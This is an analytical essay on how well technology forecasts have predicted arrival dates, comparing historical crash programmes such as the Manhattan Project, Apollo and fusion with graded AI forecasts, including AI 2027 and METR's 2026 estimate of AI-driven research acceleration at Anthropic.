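Learning curves describe products that are already on sale. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) notes that before a technology reaches the market, its cost generally doesn't follow the curve and may even rise. New technologies also have too little production to fit a curve to. A partial solution is to ask experts how complex the design is, which they judge more reliably than cost, and then use the learning rate of similar products. According to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, a test of this method on wind and two kinds of solar power gave cost ranges that overlapped with the actual costs by 83 to 100 percent. But the method still predicts how quickly a technology gets cheaper once people are making it and doesn't predict when they will first get it to work.

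When a technology doesn't exist yet, forecasters can track its components. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined the breakthroughs that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* had predicted and judged the forecasts poor. It suggests tracking components that improve steadily, such as integrated circuits, to see when they make a new product economically feasible. Compute models of AGI apply much the same method to chips.

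A component's price trend can predict when a product will arrive if the forecaster knows how cheap the component has to become. Engineers can often calculate that for an ordinary product, but nobody can for AGI. If the required price is uncertain by a factor of ten, the date is uncertain by 23 years at solar's rate of improvement and by almost five at the transistor's. Both figures are at least twice as large as the error from the trend over ten years. The same tenfold uncertainty in AGI's compute requirement makes the date uncertain by only about a year, because effective compute is growing so fast.

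The first use of a technology can also come long before its price looks reasonable. In 1956 a watt of solar capacity cost $256, or about $1,910 in 2013 money, and no household would have paid that for electricity. Two years later solar cells powered the Vanguard I satellite, because its builders were willing to pay for them.

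## How well declared goals and crash programmes predicted past technologies

Governments have sometimes promised a new technology by a stated year. If intent predicts dates better than inputs do, those promises should have been more accurate than forecasts based on existing budgets and knowledge.

### The atomic bomb

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, called hopes of harnessing atomic energy "moonshine" in 1933. Einstein compared bombarding atoms to shooting in the dark at scarce birds, and Niels Bohr also thought success was remote, according to OSTI's *Atomic Bombardment*. They had good reason to be doubtful, since every nuclear experiment of the 1930s used far more energy than it released, according to the American Institute of Physics.

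Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each split atom releases particles that split more atoms, after reading a summary of Rutherford's speech. He patented the idea in 1934, but according to the Nuclear Museum, nobody knew which elements would sustain such a reaction. Szilard was extremely determined, but for about five years his determination did not bring a chain reaction any closer.

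The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered uranium fission at the end of 1938. Enrico Fermi still considered a chain reaction a remote possibility, by which he meant 10 percent, according to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Fermi had one running in Chicago by December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's remark, as Wattenberg (1993) recalls in *The Birth of the Nuclear Age*.

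Once physicists knew about fission, forecasts became much better. In July 1941 a British government committee estimated that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945, after spending about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project. The work took four years instead of two and a half, although the Americans had almost unlimited funds and pursued several ways of making the material in parallel.

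German physicists had the same knowledge as Allied physicists, but in 1942 their government concluded that an atomic bomb would come too late to affect the war and kept the project small. The project failed partly because of this low ambition and partly because Germany's economy was smaller and under air attack. But an analyst in 1939 who counted only physicists, laboratories and uranium would have had little reason to rank Germany far behind.

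### Four presidential deadlines

NASA (1959) set target dates for its missions in a long-range plan, and put a manned flight to the Moon "beyond 1970". Over the next year its planners became more optimistic. In February 1961 a working group under George Low, who was in charge of human space flight, reported that a landing needed no invention or breakthrough. It could happen between 1968 and 1971 for a total of $7 billion, according to Logsdon's *Project Apollo*. (*Chariots for Apollo*, another history, gives the group's dates as 1968 to 1970.)

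This forecast depended on funding that President Eisenhower had refused. His advisers had estimated that a Moon landing would cost $26–38 billion on top of $8 billion for the Apollo spacecraft, and he said he was "not about to hock his jewels" for it. In March 1961, NASA asked his successor, John F. Kennedy, to restore the money for the spacecraft, but Kennedy put off the decision until the end of the year.

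Three weeks later the Soviet Union sent Yuri Gagarin into orbit, and within days an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed. On 25 May Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing on the Moon before the end of the decade. *Enchanted Rendezvous*, a history of how NASA chose its route to the Moon, describes disbelief at the goal within one of NASA's own research centres. Astronauts landed in July 1969.

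Kennedy's decision to send astronauts to the Moon gave forecasters information that no budget trend did. A forecaster who heard his speech and believed it would have predicted the date of the Moon landing more accurately than NASA's 1959 plan did. But two months before the speech, knowing Kennedy's intentions would have made a forecast worse, because he had not yet decided to pursue a landing.

Low's group predicted the date correctly but badly underestimated the cost. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts spending from 1960 to 1973 at $25.8 billion, nearly four times the group's figure. Because Kennedy had fixed the date, the project cost more instead of running late, and Congress paid the difference. Spending peaked in 1966, three years after Kennedy died in 1963, so the project no longer depended on him.

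Three later presidents set similar deadlines, and NASA missed all of them. George H. W. Bush wanted Americans on Mars by 2019, George W. Bush wanted them back on the Moon by 2020, and the first Trump administration promised a Moon landing by 2024. Budgets predicted these outcomes better than the speeches did. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, estimates that Apollo cost about $290 billion in today's money up to its first landing, and that Artemis, the current Moon programme, will have cost about $105 billion by its first landing.

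### The human genome and its rival

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as an international public effort to read all of human DNA by 2005, for about $3 billion. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a private venture, later called Celera, that would produce a version four years before the public deadline. By October the public project planned to produce a "working draft" by the end of 2001 and finish by the end of 2003, according to *New goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project* (1998).

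It looks as if one determined rival saved two years. However, NHGRI's *Genome Project Leaders Announce Intent to Finish Sequencing the Human Genome* (1998) says that the new plan came out of a year and a half of consultation, which means that the work on it began more than a year before Venter's announcement. The public institute had an obvious reason to stress this. People still disagree about whether Celera sped up the work, as yourgenome notes in *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?*

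Venter's influence is easier to see in the draft. The Scientist's *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003* describes the public draft as a response to the private venture, with roughly the same deadline. Both sides announced their drafts at the White House in June 2000, a year and a half ahead of the public project's target. Technology had also improved, and both sides had bought a new generation of automatic sequencing machines that came out in 1998.

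The public Human Genome Project announced in April 2003 that it had finished, having spent slightly less than planned. It took thirteen years and finished two years earlier than originally forecast, so someone could have predicted the date fairly well without knowing about Venter. The biologists already knew how to read DNA and mainly had to do it faster and more cheaply. Their definition of "complete" also made the date easier to meet, since the 2003 genome lacked about 8 percent of the sequence, which other researchers filled in by 2022.

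### Fusion, with a price for every date

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. In 1976 American officials made almost exactly the kind of conditional forecast for fusion that Sarma and colleagues now want for AGI. The Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) named need, intent and funding as policy variables that would affect the pace of the work. Intent meant what the nation expected by when, and how much priority it gave the programme. The plan gave a date for a demonstration power plant at five levels of effort.

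| Level of effort | Demonstration plant | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Steady research | Perhaps never | No total |
| Moderate expansion | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| Maximum | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

A faster programme cost little more, and up to a point cost less, because it had fewer years of running costs. According to the plan, all these dates depended on physics and engineering results.

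In 1980, Congress overwhelmingly passed an act that called for a $20 billion, 20-year fusion effort and a demonstration plant around the end of the century. Nobody carried out the act's provisions, according to Dean (2004), in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*. The energy crisis was ending, and a new president took office three months after the act passed.

The yearly appropriations listed in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg 2000) total about $4.5 billion in 1978 dollars for 1978 to 1998, or 29 percent of the cost of the aggressive plan. A forecaster would have learned more from a few years of these budgets than from a law that both Congress and the president had approved. The Fusion Policy Advisory Committee (1990), a government panel, set a new goal of a demonstration plant by 2025, but the program didn't receive the budgets the panel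 recommended either.

In *Reflections on Fusion's History*, Conn (1999) argues that external events, often global ones, caused every major rise and fall in support for the fusion programme, and that scientific progress brought only small gains in funding. On this account, a forecaster in 1976 would have needed to predict the price of oil to predict when fusion would arrive.

Nobody followed the 1976 fusion plan, so it isn't evidence for some supporters' claim that a lack of money is the only reason there is no fusion power plant. In 1979 the GAO, the government's auditors, warned that fusion was still in basic research and that it was too early to assume anyone had identified all the problems. By 2000, according to Rowberg, the best machines had produced about 0.6 times as much fusion power as they used for heating. A power plant would need to produce more than 10 times as much as it used.

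The National Ignition Facility in California, which pursues a different kind of fusion, did get its money but still missed its deadlines. It fires 192 laser beams at a capsule of hydrogen to achieve ignition, meaning that the fusion releases more energy than the laser delivers. Its completion date slipped from 2002 to 2009 and its cost rose from $1.1 billion to $3.5 billion, according to Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility likely to miss target success date again* (2012). The laboratory also missed its ignition deadline of 30 September 2012.

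In 2009 the leaders of the National Ignition Facility (NIF) guaranteed ignition. But as soon as experiments began, scientists found that their simulations of the imploding capsule were "alarmingly off", according to Physics Today's *NIF quest hobbled from the start*. By May 2016 the agency in charge was questioning whether the laser could ever reach ignition in its existing form, AIP reported. NIF reached ignition in December 2022, ten years after the deadline. In April 2025 an experiment there released just over four times the energy that the laser had delivered, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Record-Breaking Fusion Experiments* (2026), although the laser draws far more energy from the grid than the experiment released.

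The people who built the laser were committed and well funded, but they still forecast poorly. They were too confident in 2009, because they didn't yet understand the physics of the capsule, and too doubtful by 2016.

### Langley and the Wright brothers

Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew a steam-powered model aeroplane for more than half a mile in 1896. The American War Department then gave him $50,000 to build one that could carry a person, and the Smithsonian added more. His full-sized machine had a 52-horsepower engine, excellent for its time, but the aircraft fell into the Potomac on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December.

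Nine days later Wilbur and Orville Wright flew in North Carolina with a 12-horsepower engine, having spent less than $1,000. They had worked mainly on control, using hundreds of glider flights and a small wind tunnel. Langley had focused on power and on enlarging a design that worked as a model.

Anyone who judged the race to powered flight by budgets would have picked the wrong winner. But Langley's schedule was a good guide to the date, because the Wright brothers succeeded in the same month as his last attempt. This was partly luck, but it also reflects how often several inventors approach the same goal at once.

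The Wrights' own expectations were much less useful. Wilbur later recalled telling Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers were among the most determined people in the field, yet they flew two years later, 48 years earlier than he had predicted.

### When the Soviet Union would have a bomb

After 1945, American intelligence analysts had to predict when the Soviet Union, which was working in secret, would build an atomic bomb. They knew that a bomb was possible and roughly how long the United States had taken to build one, but not how far the Soviet programme had got.

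In October 1946, the CIA first estimated that the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes how the agency's analysts then made this estimate less accurate as they refined it. By July 1948, their earliest possible date was mid-1950 and their most probable date was mid-1953. They repeated that projection on 24 August 1949, and the Soviet Union tested its bomb five days later. The test remained secret until President Truman announced it in September. Three days before his announcement, CIA analysts again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, according to the National Security Archive.

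The estimates were based mainly on uranium supply. Pre-war geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little good ore, and America and Britain had bought up most of the supply elsewhere. The analysts therefore thought they could calculate how large a programme the Soviet Union could sustain. They didn't know that it was already mining usable deposits in the Ural Mountains.

The analysts had evidence that the calculation was wrong. From late 1946 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported on its output of very pure calcium, which is used to extract uranium metal. The works was soon shipping 30 tons a month to the Soviet Union, while the whole United States made 3–5 tons a year. That was enough calcium to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, and nobody could think of a non-nuclear use for it. In June 1947 the analysts acknowledged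 that the shipments pointed to two large reactors, but concluded that the known uranium reserves were too small to supply them.

In 1948, US intelligence analysts learned that they had underestimated Soviet uranium reserves. According to the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, they raised their forecast of how many bombs the Soviet Union would have by 1955 but did not change their forecast of when it would have its first.

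The United States took two years and seven and a half months to get from Fermi's reactor to its first bomb test. The first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946, and adding the same interval gives 8 August 1949, three weeks before the actual Soviet test. Steury thinks American experience was a poor guide to the Soviet timetable, because the Soviet Union had German scientists, espionage and the certainty that a bomb would work. The close match is partly coincidence, but it suggests that comparing the two programmes was sensible and that the analysts mainly lacked the right starting date.

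The calcium shipments were better evidence of when the first Soviet bomb test would happen than the geology was, because they showed what the Soviet government was doing rather than what it supposedly could do. Like a company's purchase contracts, they were evidence of both inputs and intent. Direct knowledge of Stalin's wishes would have been less reliable, since a secret order of June 1946 called for a bomb to be ready to test by January 1948, 20 months before the first test took place.

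In October 1949 the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* attributed the first Soviet atomic test to the top priority the government had given the programme. Analysts also misjudged when China would test a bomb. In August 1964 they saw from photographs that a Chinese test site would be ready in about two months, but they predicted no test before the end of the year because they believed China lacked the fuel. China tested a bomb in October, using uranium rather than the plutonium they had expected.

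### Fifteen to twenty-five nuclear states

In the early 1960s, politicians overestimated how quickly nuclear weapons would spread. In a debate in October 1960, Kennedy said that 10, 15 or 20 countries might have them by the end of 1964. In March 1963 he warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear-armed countries. Reactors and trained physicists were spreading quickly, so the fear was reasonable if countries build whatever they can.

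Only five countries had tested a nuclear bomb by the end of 1964. By 1975 the total was seven, counting India's test of 1974 and Israel's undeclared weapons, and today it is nine. Sweden, West Germany, Japan, Canada and others had or soon acquired the necessary industry, but none built a bomb. The forecasters were roughly right about capability but wrong to expect that most capable countries would build one.

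Kennedy said that nuclear weapons would spread unless the effort to prevent it succeeded. Such warnings helped bring about the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and the United States pressed several allies to give up their plans for nuclear weapons. His forecast may therefore have been partly right about what would have happened if nobody had acted on it.

In *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation* (1984), the political scientist Stephen Meyer tested whether capability or motive better explained countries' decisions to start nuclear weapons programmes. He estimated when each country became able to build a bomb, using indicators such as its electricity output, chemical industry and supply of nuclear engineers, and compared those dates with the decisions. Most of the countries that became able to build a bomb never started a programme, although they should have started soon afterwards if capability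 drove the decisions. Reasons for wanting a bomb, such as a nuclear-armed rival, diplomatic isolation or the wish to be a regional power, explained the decisions better, especially when Meyer also allowed for reasons to abstain, such as a nuclear-armed ally.

Sonali Singh and Christopher Way had more data for *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004), which covers 154 countries from 1945 to 2000. They distinguished exploring a weapon, pursuing one and acquiring one. For each stage they estimated a hazard, which is the chance that a country that hasn't yet reached the stage does so in a given year. In models of this kind,

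hazard = baseline × e^(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)

where each *x* is a characteristic of the country, such as its income or number of military disputes, and each *b* measures how strongly it matters.

Capability and motive both affected whether countries sought or acquired nuclear weapons. The likelihood rose once a country had a basic level of industry, and it rose with income in poor countries but not in rich ones. Long-running rivalries and frequent disputes also raised it, while an alliance with a great power lowered it. Whether the country was a democracy made little difference. But fewer than a dozen countries have ever acquired the bomb, and historians disagree about when several programmes began, so small changes in the data can change these results.

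These motives also come mostly from circumstances that an outsider can observe. Singh and Way could predict a good deal about what governments wanted without knowing who led them. This favours a version of the intent claim in which intent depends more on the situation than on the individual.

Jacques Hymans thinks the individual matters more. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), he argues that many leaders have had the means and a plausible motive to build the bomb, but very few have definitely wanted it. Those few tend to be "oppositional nationalists", who believe their country is in fundamental conflict with an enemy and is at least that enemy's equal. They want the weapon out of fear and are proud enough to believe they can manage it. Hymans measured these attitudes in the speeches of French, Australian, Argentine and Indian leaders. India's rivalries with China and Pakistan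 were decades old when Atal Bihari Vajpayee became prime minister in March 1998, and he ordered nuclear tests within weeks.

Leaders make speeches before they make decisions, so a forecaster could use this information in time. However, Hymans chose his four countries already knowing what their leaders had done. A fairer test would score the speeches of new leaders everywhere and then compare the scores with what those leaders go on to do.

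Hymans's later work, including *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), shows that a leader's desire for a bomb is a poor predictor of when the country will get one. All seven countries that started a dedicated bomb project before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three succeeded, after about 17 years on average, although the basic science was by then in textbooks. Hymans blames the later programmes' poor record on leaders who bullied their scientists and disrupted the work. Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb badly and spent heavily on it, but Iraq didn't have one when the Gulf War stopped the project in 1991. Stricter export controls probably also slowed the later programmes.

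### When a declared goal was worth believing

The table compares each project's declared goal with a forecast based on inputs or existing plans.

| Project | Forecast from inputs or earlier plans | Declared goal | Money spent | Date reached | Did researchers know the basic science? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American atomic bomb | End of 1943 | Before Germany | About $2 billion | July 1945 | Yes, from 1939 |
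| Soviet atomic bomb | Mid-1953 | January 1948 (secret) | Unknown | August 1949 | Yes |
| Moon landing | After 1970 | End of 1969 | $25.8 billion | July 1969 | Yes |
| Human genome | 2005 | End of 2003 | About $3 billion | April 2003 | Yes |
| Fusion power plant | 1990 to never, depending on funding | About 2000 | $4.5 billion by 1998, in 1978 dollars | Not yet | Only in part |
| Laser ignition | About 2010 | September 2012 | $3.5 billion to build the laser | December 2022 | Only in part |
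| Piloted aeroplane | No agreed forecast | None | Over $50,000 (Langley), under $1,000 (the Wrights) | December 1903 | Only in part |

Declared goals predicted the date better than forecasts from inputs when the basic science was known and the government paid, as with the Moon landing, the sequencing of the human genome and the Soviet atomic bomb. The Soviet target, which was secret, was off by 20 months, while the American estimate was off by almost four years. When researchers still had to discover something essential, as in both kinds of fusion, declared goals and forecasts based on budgets and simulations were both badly wrong.

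Known science was not enough to produce a bomb. Iraq also had determination and money but never built one, and most countries that could have built one never tried. Forecasts made in the 1960s about the spread of nuclear weapons failed because they lacked information about intent, and a country's capability determined only the earliest date it could have a bomb.

Several of these cases are famous because they succeeded, which makes determination look more effective than it is. Suppose a fifth of crash programmes meet their goals, and people remember nine in ten of the successes but one in ten of the failures. Then 69 percent of the programmes they remember will be successes (0.18 ÷ 0.26). The American military spent 15 years and about $1 billion on a nuclear-powered aeroplane, which Kennedy cancelled two months before he announced the goal of landing on the Moon. In 1982 Japan's government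 began a ten-year project to build a new generation of computers for AI. The project spent about $400 million but didn't produce the intelligent machines that many had expected. Few people mention either project when they discuss what a determined government can do.

Even in the successful cases, the intent that mattered was usually that of a government with a rival. Kennedy's decision to go to the Moon was the most personal, and it came within six weeks of Gagarin's flight. The best evidence that a single leader's character matters comes from Hymans, but it concerns whether a country starts a programme, and AI companies have already started trying to build AGI.

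How much we should believe a declared date for AGI therefore depends on what remains to be discovered. Low's group could list everything a Moon landing required and say that none of it needed a breakthrough. The announced plans of companies already paying for data centres should be fairly informative if today's methods need only more compute and engineering. If Benson-Tilsen is right that essential ideas are missing, those plans resemble the 2009 guarantee of ignition.

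## Which AI forecasts have come true since 2020

Nobody can grade a date for AGI yet, but many forecasts of AI test scores, revenue and scientific results can now be checked. Most of the early ones underestimated the pace of progress. According to Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra's blog, progress in language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. Crox's check of the compute models found that they also underestimated progress, because algorithms had improved much faster than Cotra and Davidson assumed. Forecasts from 2025 and 2026 are more useful for comparing researchers, professional forecasters and the public, who often answered the same questions.

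### Superforecasters, researchers and company leaders

In October 2026 Todd, who had written *Will we have AGI by 2030?* for 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of forecasts. He compared superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) with AI experts, company leaders, the public and himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. Experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

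| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
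| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI would solve a famous open maths problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 |

Most other forecasters had expected lower scores than Todd on both tests in the table, so their forecasts were even less accurate than his. The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward, in about 2054. Twenty-one months later, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt,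 the former head of Google, had predicted such results, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at only 7 percent.

Todd attributes his errors mainly to his choice of trend. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster rate would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old rate and the new one. The faster rate continued, and he would have done better to rely on the most recent data. He also underestimated how quickly low scores rise. When progress is exponential, a rise from 2 to 4 percent takes as long as a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

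Some forecasts were accurate or too high. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI and others, analyses the AI Digest's forecasting survey for 2025. Respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to reach 88 percent by the end of the year, but it reached 81. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) point out in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the same respondents guessed only about half of the AGI companies' actual revenue.

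Todd's ranking of the forecasters is weaker evidence than it would be if the questions were independent. When AI progress speeds up, models do better than expected on nearly every test at once, so the most optimistic forecasters rank highest whether or not they had real insight. Eighteen months of fast progress is therefore closer to one observation than to dozens. If progress had been slow over those months, the superforecasters would probably have ranked near the top.

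### How much to discount what company leaders say

When people building AI say "in six months", Todd reads it as six to eighteen months, but it is unclear how to apply his rule to longer forecasts. The rule could mean adding up to a year to any forecast or multiplying the forecast by up to three. Demis Hassabis, for example, expects AGI in two to three years, as Kanchwala reported. The first method makes that two to four years, and the second makes it two to nine. Todd's 18 months of results can't show which is right.

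Dario Amodei's best-known forecast shows how much a grade depends on when the forecast is checked. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months. Seven months later, in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Redwood Research thought the forecast had failed, even on the charitable reading that he meant only Anthropic's code. *2025 in AI predictions*, a list of graded forecasts, also marks it false. Todd's discount would have given Amodei until September 2026, so autumn 2025 was too early to determine whether the forecast was wrong or just late.

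Anthropic has also published an official date, apparently the only AI company to do so. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting*, it told the American government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, so the forecast can soon be checked. The term means systems at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines.

Elon Musk's predicted dates have been wrong so regularly that even allowing for reasonable delays doesn't make them reliable. According to a comment on *The case for AGI by 2030*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he promised fully self-driving cars within about a year in almost every year from 2015 to 2025. Tripling the timeline in his first promise would have moved it only to 2018. He also predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. In 2025, he said that superintelligence might arrive that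 year and otherwise "next year for sure", a deadline that falls at the end of this month.

Musk's resolve helped him build a data centre in 122 days, but that project used known engineering. Self-driving cars needed researchers to solve problems that nobody had solved, and judging by his record, his resolve was almost no help in predicting when they would succeed.

A simple test of any leader's forecasts is whether the predicted time to AGI shrinks as the years pass. A person who says "one year away" for ten years running gives no information about the date. The comment about Musk includes a similar complaint about Amodei, who said in a 2023 interview that something much like AGI was two to three years away and gave the same estimate 20 months later. Hassabis, by contrast, has brought his predicted date closer.

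Leaders have reasons to name early dates. Investors will pay more for a company that expects AGI in two years than in twenty, and recruits may accept shares instead of salary. A missed date does the forecaster little harm, since they rarely agreed to a test beforehand. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), an anonymous blog post, describes a usual pattern in which people who benefit from hype give aggressive dates and then quietly revise them. But early dates alone don't reveal a leader's motive, because people who think AGI is near are more likely to start a company to build it, so even honest founders would be early on average.

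Published success rates don't show how large the bias is. In August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted one success among five settled forecasts, a gold-medal score by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four failures include Amodei's forecast about code, one of Musk's forecasts, and Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. But the site picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than average. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades its own year-ahead predictions and counts 33 of 69 as full successes and 13 as partial ones. Both success rates are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were.

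### How AI 2027 has held up

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to grade because its scenario includes so many numbers. For each number, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both worked on it, estimated a pace of progress, where 1 means the world is moving as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. OpenAI's valuation is a rough example. The company was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. The scenario had valuations of $500 billion by June, but OpenAI reached that figure in October. Six months of real time therefore covered two months of the scenario, a pace of about a third.

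In February 2026 they estimated the overall pace at roughly 65 percent. By July, with more data, they had raised the estimate to about 75 percent, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70 to 90 percent. The figure depends on the averaging method: in February, averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75 percent, with a median of 84 percent.

The scenario's accuracy varies widely in the details. OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. By September 2026, according to Todd, the leading company was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with the $38 billion forecast. The scenario forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. AI also sped up software research less than the scenario forecast,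 mostly because the scenario's starting estimate of the speed-up was too high.

Some of the clearest failures were forecasts of what people would choose to do. In mid-2026, the scenario has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and giving priority to acquiring compute, but Lifland and colleagues see no sign of that. The scenario also has the leading American company securing its systems against well-resourced criminals, which they think neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has done. The figures for China's share of compute (12 percent) and how far China lags behind the best American models (six months) still look reasonable. Forecasts of inputs held up better here than forecasts of decisions, though this is one scenario with few decisions to check.

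When *AI 2027* was published, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading it as an 80th-percentile scenario for speed, since most of its authors had later median dates. Slower progress than the scenario describes therefore doesn't mean they were wrong about the date. If the world is moving three-quarters as fast as a deliberately fast scenario, the forecast has done well, and Todd counts it among the most accurate.

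The group's own dates have moved later and then earlier in the meantime. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind the scenario had. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. Their main reasons in April were that AI was completing longer coding tasks than expected and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed them. They didn't cite any change in spending or in anyone's plans.

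### METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is moving

The next revision was larger. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, sent a small team to Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute and staffing. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

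Most of the published evidence comes from an index that combines many tests into one score. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the new rate at 1.9 times the old one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI itself now accounts for perhaps 80 percent of it, although other causes probably mattered more at first.

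The estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check the rest because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

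If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80 percent of the extra 0.9, then AI alone makes progress roughly 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland and colleagues use the same figure and find that it is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. With the all-developer ratio of 1.4, AI's contribution would be only about 1.3, which would have surprised few people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

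If AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast, it must speed up individual researchers by much more, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Better algorithms supply only part of the growth in effective compute. If their share is normally 40 percent and everything else grows as before, algorithms must improve 2.75 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast (0.6 + 0.4 × 2.75 = 1.7). Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Researchers would then have to work 2.75² times as fast, or about 7.6 times. New ideas also become harder to find, and Cotra's final estimate, which is very uncertain, is about 10 times. Anthropic's staff estimate about 12 times.

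### Why the AI Futures Project moved its forecast to 2027

Lifland and colleagues had published their previous forecasts less than three months earlier. Even in their most aggressive model, with Kokotajlo's settings, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 was less than 4 percent. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029. Now all of them think an SAR will likely arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown.

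Someone who fully trusted the old model shouldn't have changed their estimate so much. Suppose the chance of such a speed-up was 4 percent, and METR would report one with 80 percent probability if it was happening and 10 percent if it wasn't. After the report, the chance that it was happening would still be only 25 percent (0.032 ÷ 0.128). The authors concluded instead that something was wrong with their model. They had some reason to, since Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x six weeks before METR's report, according to Mowshowitz. He was surprised that so many people were surprised.

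To find the new date, they extrapolated several measures of how much of the researchers' work AI can do.

| What they extrapolated | Method | Arrival of SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research judgement ("taste") | Extend the recent rate of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Extend the exponential growth of the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Degree of automation | Extend the change in how much of Anthropic's research work AI does | Late 2027 |
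| Software speed-up per point of general capability | Extend the growth of this ratio | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model | Keep only the simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well but are not independent, because several of them depend on data from one company, Anthropic. Its staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them, and if Anthropic is ahead of the rest of the industry, its figures are less representative of other companies.

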